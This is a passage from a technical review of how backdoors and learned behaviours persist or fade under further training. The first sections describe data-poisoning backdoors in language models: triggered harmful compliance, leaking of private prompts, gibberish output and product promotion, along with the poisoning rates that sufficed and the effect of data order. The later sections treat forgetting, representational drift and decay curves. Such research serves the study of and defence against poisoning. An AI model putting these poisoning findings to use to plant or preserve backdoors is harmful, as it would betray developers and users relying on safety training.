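Enough clean training did almost disable another backdoor, a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. All the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, and the trigger almost never worked after 100,000 harmless examples at a constant learning rate. Those examples included no harmful requests, so they did not teach the model to refuse them. The model still ended up refusing triggered requests that it had previously answered, although such data weakened refusals in other studies.

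The order of the data also affected how easily the model learned the backdoor. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run were enough to install it, and some of the effect remained at the end. The same 20 examples had no effect when they came after the clean data. Souly and colleagues infer that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn without completely erasing an existing one. A relearning test for such a backdoor would therefore need a control model that had the same clean fine-tuning but no poisoned examples, rather than a fresh model.

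Training against the backdoored response weakens a backdoor much faster, even when the examples don't contain the trigger. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%, but more training did not eliminate it. The link between the trigger and German may have survived because the examples discouraged German answers in general, much as pirate training discouraged every response that did not sound like a pirate.

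It can also be hard to tell whether a backdoor was revived or never lost. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that clean preference training brought fine-tuned backdoors to near zero in four models. They concluded that this training had only deactivated the backdoors, because the backdoors worked when the preference data was poisoned too. But in those runs the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data, so it may have preserved the backdoor rather than revived it. When they added a clean stage between the two poisoned stages, the later poisoning failed to restore the backdoor.

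### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Sleeper Agents and its replication installed backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of data. An attacker might instead slip poisoned text into the web pages that developers collect for pretraining. The backdoor would then have to survive the rest of pretraining and every later training stage.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. They tested four attacks separately:

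- producing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the private prompt after a trigger
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- favoring a chosen product or false claim, with no trigger

Every attack except the harmful-compliance one measurably affected the finished models. The gibberish attack was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

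Safety training may have defeated the harmful-compliance attack because the two overlap closely. Safety training teaches the model to respond safely to harmful requests, and the attack differs only in adding a trigger. Nothing in the later training is as close to the gibberish attack. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, the models may also have been too weak to learn the behavior, since they had trained on only about 5% of the data used for a full model of this type.

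However, the trigger clearly still changed the poisoned models' output. When it was present, they often produced broken text instead of a refusal or a harmful answer. A safety classifier rated this text no worse than the clean models' output.

These results also provide little evidence about the rate of decay. Zhang and colleagues could not easily measure most of the attacks before the models had learned to hold a conversation, so they compared finished models with unpoisoned ones. An attack that failed at the end might have faded during the later stages, or the model might never have learned it.

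*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked a backdoor through more stages of training, in models that write computer commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A different design for the poisoned text produced a much weaker backdoor, so this result does not generalize to all pretraining poison.

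In the study, models pretrained on clean data never produced the malicious command, even when the prompt contained the trigger, so the behavior can be attributed to the poison. The poisoned models produced it in 0.0% of responses to a standard set of ordinary prompts, and in at most 0.06% of responses to the test prompts with the trigger removed. A developer who did not know the trigger would have measured a rate of practically zero at every stage and could not have tracked the behavior's decay.

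### Does each clean step remove the same share?

Some proposed defenses rely on clean training to remove backdoors. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose owner gives each training step to one of many outside trainers, some of them malicious. They use the term "absorption" for the fading of a backdoor under honest steps, and describe it by the proportional drop in attack success after each clean update. If that proportion is constant, the success rate declines exponentially.

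Seddik and colleagues also define an absorption lifespan, the number of consecutive clean steps for which the success rate stays above a chosen threshold. They tested it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with a 3×3-pixel patch as the trigger. With a threshold of 50%, the lifespan was 27 steps. If the success rate starts at 100%, this means losing about 2.4% of the remaining rate at each step.

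A single crossing point cannot show that the decay is exponential. The table compares a constant rate of decay per step with a logarithmic decline, both chosen to start at 100% and reach 50% at step 28.

| Clean steps | Constant decay per step | Logarithmic decline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 64% |
| 28 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 8% | 31% |
| 280 | 0.1% | 16% |

The backdoor could still work about one time in six at step 280, although constant decay would have nearly eliminated it by then.

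The evidence from language models is mostly against constant-rate (exponential) decay. Souly and colleagues measured a roughly logarithmic decline. Their curves also cross, which exponential decay can't explain because two exponentials that start at the same height never meet again. The return of backdoors is a more basic problem, since the success rate can't rise without new poison if every clean step reduces it. A lifespan measured in steps would have to be remeasured for each learning rate.

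Seddik and colleagues' main calculation needs only the lifespan, and not the exact shape of the decay. They treat training as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Once the backdoor works, the honest trainers have to complete an unbroken run of clean steps to push it below the threshold, and any malicious step sends the count back to zero. If q is the chance that a step is honest, p = 1 − q, and π is the lifespan, the expected time to absorb the backdoor is

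μ = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p · q^(π+1))

With a lifespan of 27 steps, this comes to about 180 steps if 90% of the trainers are honest and more than 500 million if half are malicious. In the image classifier, with half the trainers malicious, the backdoor did resurge repeatedly, and its success rate was 99.5% after 10,000 steps. The success rate fell to 7.2% when the owner also checked 10% of the steps and gave less work to trainers caught cheating, so most of the protection in that setting came from catching the attackers.

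The measured success rates stayed between the theory's best and worst cases, but this is a weak test of how the backdoor decays because those limits can be very far apart. In one of the paper's examples, with 90% honest trainers, they are 0.02% and 69%.

Seddik and colleagues describe a backdoor as eradicated once its lifespan has passed, but their chain also includes the assumption that, after absorption, one malicious step would make it work again. In the case most favorable to the attacker, this remains true however many clean steps follow. Installing the backdoor in the image classifier took two malicious steps, so under this assumption restoring it would take one, though the experiment did not measure this.

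## Fast changes in output and slow drift in internal representations

When a behavior disappears from a model's output, the internal features that supported it may survive for some time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with known rules, then removed half the rules from the training data. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but could still interpret those rules in their input for orders of magnitude longer.

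### An artificial language with known rules

The language follows the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on down to the visible tokens. Every symbol has several possible expansions, called synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can recover the hidden symbols from the sequence.

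A tiny version might have three symbols at each level and two expansions for each symbol.

| Hidden symbol | Kept expansion | Deleted expansion |
|---|---|---|
| X | A B | C C |
| Y | C A | B B |
| Z | B C | A A |
| A | a b | c b |
| B | a c | b b |
| C | b a | c c |

With all the rules, X can become A B, and then "abac", "abbb", "cbac" or "cbbb". The whole language has 24 sequences, but only three remain with just the kept rules: "abac", "baab" and "acba".

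The main experiment used 24 symbols per level, six expansions per symbol and four levels of rules, which produce sequences of 16 tokens. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 12.6 million parameters for a million steps on the full language, then fine-tuned it for up to 10 million steps on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. This restriction cut the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. The learning rate stayed constant, so a falling rate could not create a false plateau.

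The fine-tuning data trained the model against using the deleted rules in its output, because it contained only kept expansions where the model had previously seen both kinds. It included no new rules and no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones. The deleted expansions also never appeared in the input, so no training example depended on whether the model could still read them. The experiment therefore combines opposed training of the model's output with passive forgetting of its ability to interpret the deleted rules.

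### Measuring output, features and use in context

To measure generation, Luo and colleagues had the model write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and parsed them with the original rules. They recorded the share of expansions at each level that used a deleted rule. This share started at one half.

The internal features were measured by comparing the model's activations on pairs of inputs such as "abac" and "cbac", which differ only in how they spell the hidden symbol A. After pretraining, the activations just before the last token were almost identical for such pairs, because both spellings imply the same thing about what comes next. The overlap between the activations, q, is close to 1 when the model treats the two spellings alike. The overlap when the hidden symbol itself is replaced provides a reference level. If q falls to that level, the model separates a deleted spelling from the symbol's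 other spellings as much as it separates different symbols.

The remaining test was whether the model could use a deleted rule in the context to predict a token that followed the kept rules. Suppose the input in the tiny language is "cba". Under a deleted rule, "cb" means A. The only kept rule whose right side starts with A is X → A B, and B is now always "ac", so the next token should be c. A model that no longer interprets "cb" as A cannot determine whether the last "a" begins "ac" or "ab".

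### The output changes first

During fine-tuning, the share of deleted rules in the output fell to near zero at every level and stayed low. The model made some grammatical errors at first, but these soon became rare, so general damage does not explain the decline. Meanwhile, q stayed close to 1. Predictions from contexts containing deleted rules even improved for a while, as did those from ordinary contexts.

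After orders of magnitude more training, q began to fall toward the reference level, and predictions from those contexts worsened at about the same time. All the hidden levels the researchers probed began to degrade together, although the model had learned them one after another in pretraining. The results were similar for languages with eight and ten expansions per symbol.

Anyone who measured only the output would have seen a plateau near zero for most of the run and missed that the model was later losing the features too.

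The researchers also tested whether a prompt could bring the deleted rules back. They gave the model the first half of a sequence from the original language, in which about half the expansions used deleted rules, and let it write the second half. After the fast suppression, the model usually identified the hidden symbol behind the first half correctly, but it continued with kept rules. So features can survive even when this kind of prompt doesn't revive the behavior.

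Much later in fine-tuning, more second halves no longer fitted their first halves. The share of deleted rules at the top level, which joins the two halves, also rose. The researchers attribute this rise to chance rather than recovery, because a second half written without regard to the first will sometimes complete a deleted rule.

### Why higher-level rules take longer to disappear

Deleted rules disappeared from the output in order, starting with the lowest level. The time this took was consistent with

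t ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2)

where m_keep is the number of expansions kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level of the rule. With three kept expansions, each level takes √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the one below. The fourth level takes about 5.2 times as long as the first.

Luo and colleagues relate this to the strength of the training signal. The first update changes the model's predictions roughly in proportion to how much the next-token probabilities differ between the old and new data. At the lowest level, a token that used to have six equally likely partners now has three. The probability of each kept partner rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and that of each deleted partner falls to 0.

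A higher-level rule has a weaker effect on any single token, because further random choices come between them. With ℓ levels of choices, about m_keep^ℓ equally likely paths lead to the next token, and averaging over many random paths evens out the differences between tokens. The typical change in a token's probability is approximately

Δp ≈ √[(1/v) · (1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)]

where v is the number of symbols per level and m is the original number of expansions. If the time needed is inversely proportional to this signal, and m_keep is much smaller than m, the scaling above follows.

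But in most of the experiments, m_keep was half of m. When three of six expansions are kept, the full expression predicts that the fourth level takes about 3.8 times as long as the first, rather than 5.2 times.

Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument is justified only for the lowest level. It assumes that the model can reach the new probabilities by reweighting fixed features, and that the initial push stays constant until the output changes. At higher levels, the predictions depend on nonlinear combinations of features, and learning the lowest level has already changed the push. To check this, they fine-tuned a linear approximation of the model whose features could not adapt. The lowest-level rules began to disappear on the same schedule as in the full model, but the higher-level rules took longer.

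The scaling therefore appears consistently in the measurements but has not yet been explained above the lowest level. The comparison also suggests that some features change during the fast phase, even though the model still treats kept and deleted spellings alike.

### Steady pushes and random steps

The slow phase depends on how Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, the update is

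Δθ = −η · ḡ / (r + ε)

where η is the learning rate, ḡ is a running average of recent gradients, r is a running measure of their typical size and ε is a small constant. If the gradient always has the same sign, ḡ and r are about equal in size. The weight then moves by about η per step, even if the gradient is tiny, and after t steps it has moved by about ηt.

If the sign instead varies at random from batch to batch, most of the steps cancel. The typical distance after t steps is then only about η√t, as in a random walk. Moving a weight by a distance d therefore takes

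t ≈ d/η for a steady push

t ≈ (d/η)² for random steps

For example, moving a weight by 0.01 would take these numbers of steps:

| Cause of movement | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | One-third of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push | 100 | 300 |
| Random steps | 10,000 | 90,000 |

Cutting the learning rate to a third makes a steady change take three times as long and a random one nine times as long. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a similar contrast for plain gradient descent, where a steady signal grows in proportion to training time and batch noise grows only with the square root of training time.

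Luo and colleagues tested the prediction with learning rates of 3×10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ and 3×10⁻⁵. The three curves for the share of deleted rules in the output coincided when plotted against t·η, and the curves for q coincided when plotted against t·η². Neither set coincided on the other scale. In the later part of training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values grew in proportion to √t, and those curves also coincided when plotted against t·η².

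This is good evidence that a steady push suppresses the output and that noise later degrades the features. It also means that no single measure of training progress suits both phases. The fast phase follows the summed learning rate, but if the noise account is right, the slow phase should follow the sum of the squared learning rates. Training for 3,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ or 1,000 steps at 3×10⁻⁴ gives the same summed learning rate, so both runs should suppress the output about equally. But the run at the lower rate would get only a third as far through the slow phase.

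The replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that backdoors took more than ten times as long to remove at a third of the learning rate, but it did not test whether they followed this scaling.

### Changing the loss and restraining the weights

Continued suppression of deleted continuations did not cause the slow decline in q. Ordinary training keeps lowering the probability of these continuations even when the model almost never produces them, and this pressure could eventually have damaged the features. Luo and colleagues removed it by ignoring any wrong token whose score was more than 8 nats below the highest, which makes it less than about 1/3,000 as likely as the top token. The share of deleted rules in the output then stopped falling at a small value, but q declined along the same curve as before.

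The researchers also restrained the weights directly. After each Adam update, they moved every weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its pretrained value θ₀:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. If the remaining movement is random, with steps of about η, a weight's typical distance from θ₀ should settle near √(η/2λ). In the experiment, the distance did settle, and at a lower value when the pull was stronger.

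With a strong enough pull, the model kept its features for the deleted rules for the whole run but stopped generating those rules just as quickly. Suppressing the behavior therefore required only a small change to the weights. The result also shows that a model can go millions of training steps without producing a behavior and still keep the features behind it.

Weight decay, a common training setting, pulls the weights toward zero instead of toward their old values. It shrinks them substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1. The features disappeared sooner when this time was shorter than the time the noise needed to erase them.

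Steady movement can therefore destroy the features too. The best evidence that noise was the cause in the ordinary runs is how the slow phase depended on the learning rate.

### Why nothing holds the features in place

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, explain how noise can change features while the output stays the same. Their network multiplies an input x by a matrix U to get hidden activations, then multiplies those by W to get the output:

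ŷ = WUx

Replacing W with WQ and U with Q⁻¹U leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, but it changes the hidden activations. Many settings of the weights are therefore equally good. (In their network, a penalty on large weights narrows the choice to rotations.)

When noise moves the weights away from this set of solutions, the error rises and the gradient pulls them back. Movement along the set doesn't raise the error, so the weights wander along it at random and the hidden activations gradually rotate. Activations drifted more slowly for inputs the network saw more often.

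Luo and colleagues propose that the features for deleted rules are unprotected for a similar reason. They assume that once the output has adapted, the training data no longer uses those features, so the average gradient neither preserves nor damages them. Random steps then accumulate until the model can no longer interpret the deleted rules.

Neuroscientists usually use "representational drift" for changes in neural activity that leave performance the same, and *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes it from learning and forgetting. Luo and colleagues' experiment fits the descriptions of both drift and forgetting, because performance on the fine-tuning data stays good while the model loses the ability to read the deleted rules.

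Drift also complicates the use of linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a decoder fitted to a network's original activations quickly got worse as the weights drifted, even though the network still computed the same function. An old probe may therefore fail only because the features have moved.

Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a new probe at each checkpoint. But they fitted it only to sequences that used kept rules, then tested it on sequences that used deleted ones. The probe's failure showed that the model no longer represented the two kinds of rule in the same way. Information about the deleted rules might still have been present in another form, which a probe trained on deleted rules could reveal. The worsening predictions show that the model was no longer making good use of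 any such information.

### Relearning slows before the features disappear

Luo and colleagues also tested how quickly the model could relearn the deleted rules. They took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, trained each one on the full language again, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the expansions at each level. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the same language.

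From a checkpoint between the fast and slow phases, the model relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than the untrained network learned them, and the advantage was largest at the higher levels. From the latest checkpoint, when the features were gone, the model relearned only the top level faster than the untrained network and the lower three more slowly. It never relearned the lowest level faster, because an untrained network learns that level in very few steps and the fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression.

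Relearning began to slow while the linear probe's accuracy was still close to 100%. During this time, the model assigned the deleted rules lower and lower probability, so relearning them took more steps. Slower relearning alone therefore doesn't show that the features have decayed.

This test used a single random seed. The untrained network was also not a matched control, because it had to learn the kept rules as well as the deleted ones.

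### Forgetting French

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents in which each sentence appeared at random in English or French. They then trained it on English alone.

The share of French in the model's output collapsed well before step 100, but its internal representation of French degraded only after about that point, as measured by comparing activations for normal sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. As fine-tuning continued, the two sets of activations became more alike for French, which suggests that the model was losing its sensitivity to how the words fit together.

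The model's ability to use French as context also declined on the slower schedule. Before the representation degraded, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence about as much as an English passage did. By the end of training, it helped barely more than unrelated French text.

The speed of relearning changed at the same transition. When the researchers resumed bilingual training after 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took much longer, nearly as long as a model that had trained only on English from the start. The English-only model is a much better control than an untrained network, because training on English alone gave it a head start in learning French. By 1,000 steps, most of the advantage specific to having learned French had gone.

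English and Turkish, which have much less structure in common, gave a similar result. Weight decay is unlikely to explain the slow phase in these models. At the learning rate and decay coefficient used, it would need about 170,000 steps to have a large effect, and models trained without it behaved similarly.

The two phases were much closer together than in the artificial language. There was no relearning test between steps 100 and 1,000, so quick relearning could have disappeared anywhere in that range.

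Evidence from larger models is limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code rewritten into a single format. In one experiment, they changed all indentation to four spaces. In another, they replaced older ways of inserting values into text with f-strings, a newer Python format. They found a similar separation between output and internal features in only some cases. Their results don't show how common the two phases are in large pretrained models.

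### Slow forgetting from a steady push

Slow forgetting does not have to come from noise. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, describe a small but steady push on the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. For a token that is not the correct next one, the gradient on its embedding is

p·h

where p is the probability the model gives the token and h is the current activation. The update always lowers the token's score in that context. If the token is rare in the new data, few examples push it back up. The gradient may be tiny, but Adam turns a consistent gradient into a nearly full-size step.

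Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by freezing the output embeddings with the smallest typical gradients while models trained on Korean text. This prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without reducing how much Korean they learned. Freezing input embeddings with equally small gradients had almost no effect in the four models with separate input and output embeddings.

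Raising ε in Adam's update for only the output embeddings also reduced forgetting. For a weight with a typical gradient of 10⁻⁶, an ε of 10⁻⁸ allows 99% of a full step, while 10⁻⁴ allows only 1%. Across seven settings, raising ε prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting. Editing the affected embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of it.

The same process could have contributed to the loss of French. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model used the same embeddings for input and output, so when English training pushed down the scores of French tokens, it also changed how the model read them. At a third of the learning rate, the loss of French features should take about three times as long if a steady push causes it and about nine times as long if noise does, so repeating the experiment at that rate would help show which cause matters more. Luo and colleagues report this comparison only for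 the artificial language, where the deleted rules use the same tokens as the kept ones.

Palit and colleagues found that old facts erode slowly, which may be another steady push. In their simplified model, the representation of an old fact gradually moves toward the answers of new facts with similar questions. The learning rate only rescales time in their analysis, so this erosion should follow the threefold rule rather than the ninefold one.

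The noise account may also apply only when the new data is narrower than the old. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones. The model first fell back to predictions that the unchanged lower levels could support, then learned the new rules level by level. The researchers tested only the new associations, so it is unclear how long the old ones survived.

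### What earlier probe studies found

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a network's output and internal features can change by different amounts. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on five image classes and then on five others. They compared each layer's activations before and after training on the second task using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1. Layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a great deal. Resetting the later layers to their old weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task.

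*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with linear probes. The ResNet classifier's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a new probe on its last block fell by only 5.7 percentage points. The table shows the results for the last three blocks, with the CKA scores from the earlier study.

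| Block | Probe before second task | Probe after second task | CKA similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 (last) | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In block 4, the similarity score was only 0.31, but the probe lost one point. Activations can therefore change a great deal while the classes remain easy to tell apart. Luo and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares two inputs at the same checkpoint, so a change that affects both inputs in the same way doesn't alter the result.

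A small drop in probe accuracy can still hide a large loss. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, point out that a network may have useful features for a task before it trains on it. They divide the later loss by what the network gained:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy before it)

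If a probe's accuracy is 70% before the network trains on a task, 80% just after and 72% later, it has fallen only 8 points, but that is 80% of the gain from training on the task. On a sequence of 19 image tasks, Hess and colleagues found that for all but the first few tasks, the features lost almost all of their gain, much as the output did. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduced the effect on another sequence, where probe accuracy quickly fell back to its level before the network trained on the task.

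The networks seemed to retain more features from the first few tasks than from later ones. To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained control networks on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end of the sequence, probes for the omitted task did almost as well on the control as on the network that had trained on it. The surviving features were mostly ones that the networks could also learn from the other tasks.

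A similar control matters for unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods reduced an image classifier's accuracy on a class to zero, but a linear probe could still identify the class well. This result should be compared with the probe result for a network retrained without images of that class.

Hess and colleagues' networks lost task-specific features much sooner than Luo and colleagues' models lost the deleted rules. One possible reason is that each new image task required new distinctions, and learning them could overwrite old features directly. The restricted language required nothing new, so the unused features for the deleted rules could survive until random changes gradually degraded them.

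## How mixed decay rates and shrinking gradients produce a fast drop and a slow tail

Luo and colleagues' evidence for two separate processes came from varying the learning rate and measuring internal features. The shape of a decay curve alone would not have been enough, because a single process can also produce a fast drop and a slow tail. This can happen if new data changes some directions in the weights much faster than others, if a set of facts mixes fragile items with durable ones, or if the training signal against a behavior weakens as the behavior becomes rarer.

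### Fast, slow and untouched directions

The simplest case is a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the model has three weights, and its old behavior is to output 1 when all three inputs are 1. In the new data, the target output is always 0, and the inputs vary independently around zero.

| Weight | Value after old training | Typical input size in new data | Curvature | Decay rate per step |
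|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| w₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| w₃ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curvature measures how sharply the error on the new data rises as a weight moves away from its best value. For squared error it equals the mean square of the input. Gradient descent shrinks each weight at a rate equal to the learning rate, here 0.1, times the curvature. After t steps, the output for the old input is approximately

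r(t) = 0.6·e^(−0.1t) + 0.3·e^(−0.001t) + 0.1

| Step | Old output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 |

At step 100, w₂ is still declining, but so slowly that someone who stopped there would see a plateau just below 0.4. The actual floor is 0.1, because the new data never uses the third input. The same update rule acts on all three weights throughout.

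In a larger linear model, the directions are usually combinations of weights, but the formula has the same form:

r(t) = c + Σ aᵢ·e^(−ηλᵢt)

Here η is the learning rate, λᵢ is the curvature of the new data along direction i, and aᵢ is the part of the old output that depends on that direction and will disappear. Directions with zero curvature contribute the constant c, which is the floor.

It is hard to estimate c from the early part of the curve. For example, the curve 0.6·e^(−0.1t) + 0.4·e^(−0.00073t) has no floor, but it stays within 0.005 of the curve above for the first 500 steps, a difference that ordinary noise in a test score would hide. By step 5,000 it has fallen to 0.01, while the curve above is at 0.10.

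A linear model can forget and then partly recover without rehearsal. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues, 2021) reports this in a single-layer linear network and calls it overshoot. Two decaying exponentials with opposite signs can produce such a curve. For example, if the output is 0.9·e^(−0.1t) − 0.3·e^(−0.01t) + 0.4, it starts at 1, drops to 0.21 around step 38 and climbs back toward 0.40.

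### What sets the floor in theory

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyzed linear models with enough weights to fit each task in many ways. When such a model trains on a new task until the error is zero, gradient descent ends at the nearest set of weights that fits the new data. If w* is a set of weights that fits every task, then

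w_after − w* = P·(w_before − w*)

where P is the projection that keeps the directions the new data leaves untouched and removes the rest. The floor therefore depends on how the old and new inputs overlap.

Suppose each of two tasks has a single input of length 1, the model has two weights, and the angle between the inputs is φ. If the model is a distance m from w*, the weights that fit both tasks, after learning the old task, its error on that task after learning the new one is m·sin φ·cos φ. This is 0.17m at 10°, 0.50m at 45° and 0.17m at 80°. The error is greatest at intermediate angles because nearly identical inputs have nearly the same correct output, and inputs at right angles use separate weights. Evron and colleagues also found that intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass through two tasks, but that small angles cause the most after many repetitions.

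Extra weights can raise the floor by leaving more directions unchanged. If the new data covers 100 randomly oriented directions, a model with 200 weights keeps on average half the squared length of an old weight vector, and a model with 1,000 keeps 90%. Goldfarb and Hand (2025) prove in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* that, for a linear model trained on two tasks, enough extra weights alone can keep the error on the old task low. This fits Bethune and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less, although language models are far from linear.

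Other results concern repeated exposure to the same tasks. Evron and colleagues showed that when tasks come in random order, average forgetting after k tasks is at most about d/k, where d is the number of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) removed the dependence on d but gave a slower rate, k^(−1/4), and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improved that to 1/k. In these bounds, k counts whole tasks, each trained to convergence and drawn repeatedly from the same collection. The bounds show that a model can reach weights that suit all the tasks, but they don't describe how a score falls while the model trains on one of them.

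Two-layer networks are more like real ones because their features can change. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, trained a "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. The student had a separate output layer for each teacher, so it could forget only through changes in its shared features. They derived equations for the student's error at every step that closely matched a simulation with 10,000 inputs. Again, teachers of intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting. Similarity affected the initial speed of forgetting, its maximum and its long-run level in different ways, so here too the early slope is not a reliable guide to the endpoint.

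Asanuma and colleagues let two tasks share only some of their inputs. If each task uses 60% of all inputs and 20% of all inputs are common to both, training on the new task cannot change two-thirds of the weights the old task relies on. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) extends guarantees of low forgetting to neural networks, but only in the "kernel regime", where the features barely change during training and the network behaves much like a linear model.

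In practice, a floor of this kind may not last. Weight decay shrinks even the weights that the gradient leaves untouched. Adam can also move weights along a direction in which plain gradient descent would not move them. For example, if two inputs always appear in a ratio of 10 to 1, plain gradient descent changes their weights in the same ratio. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it changes both by about the same amount, which shifts the combination of weights that the data does not constrain.

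### Averages over fragile and durable items

The same sum of exponentials appears when each fact fades at its own constant rate and a researcher plots the average. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* works out the case in which the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. If fact i has a score of e^(−μᵢt), the average over many facts is

(1 + b·t)^(−a)

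where a sets the shape of the distribution of rates and b its scale. This is exactly a power law, although every fact decays exponentially.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the average decay rate starts at 10% per step. The average score falls to 0.50 by step 10, 0.09 by step 100 and 0.01 by step 1,000. A single fact that decayed at a constant 10% per step would score 0.00005 by step 100. At step 100, most of the remaining average score comes from durable facts, so the average decays at only 0.9% per step.

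An exact power law requires gamma-distributed rates, but half-normal rates and uniform rates starting at zero also give a tail close to 1/t. The average stays exponential only if all the rates are identical.

A half-life taken from an average can therefore be misleading. In the example above, the score halves after 10 steps, but the next two halvings take 20 and 40 steps. *ForgetBench* (2026), which tests how well language models keep facts added by successive edits, defines the half-life as the number of edits until average accuracy on facts of the same age has halved. The rates that Feng and colleagues measured could be misleading for the same reason, since they are averages over ten tasks.

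Recall can show a fast drop and a slow tail even if individual facts don't decay exponentially. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) models memories that a person can recall only while their strength is above a threshold. Suppose the strengths are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0, and every memory loses 0.01 per step. The share above the threshold is 98% at the start, 50% at step 200, 16% at step 300 and 2% at step 400. From step 200 on, the share drops fast and then slowly, even though every memory weakens at a constant rate. The model also predicts that forgetting can speed up over time when scores start high, and an experiment with 99 people supported this.

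### The dispute over human data

In the 1990s, psychologists began arguing that the power law of human forgetting might come from averaging. Defenders of the law replied that a power law also fits individual people's curves better than an exponential does. *The form of the forgetting curve and the fate of memories* (Averell and Heathcote) tested memory from one minute to 28 days after study and modeled each participant separately. An exponential fitted the individual data best, but a Bayesian comparison that accounts for how easily each formula can fit data generated by the other favored the power law. All the analyses supported a forgetting curve that levels off above chance.

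Anderson (1999) notes the objection that most power-law fits leave out the constant term for the floor, and that exponentials might fit better if it were included. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, compared five formulas on 916 data sets. The power law was not most often the best fit, and logarithmic curves, straight lines and exponentials in the square root of time did better overall. However, the five formulas did not include a plain exponential, and none had a separate floor.

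Data on individual people cannot settle the question, because each person's score is still an average over many items. Researchers who study networks can avoid this averaging by recording the probability of each fact at every checkpoint.

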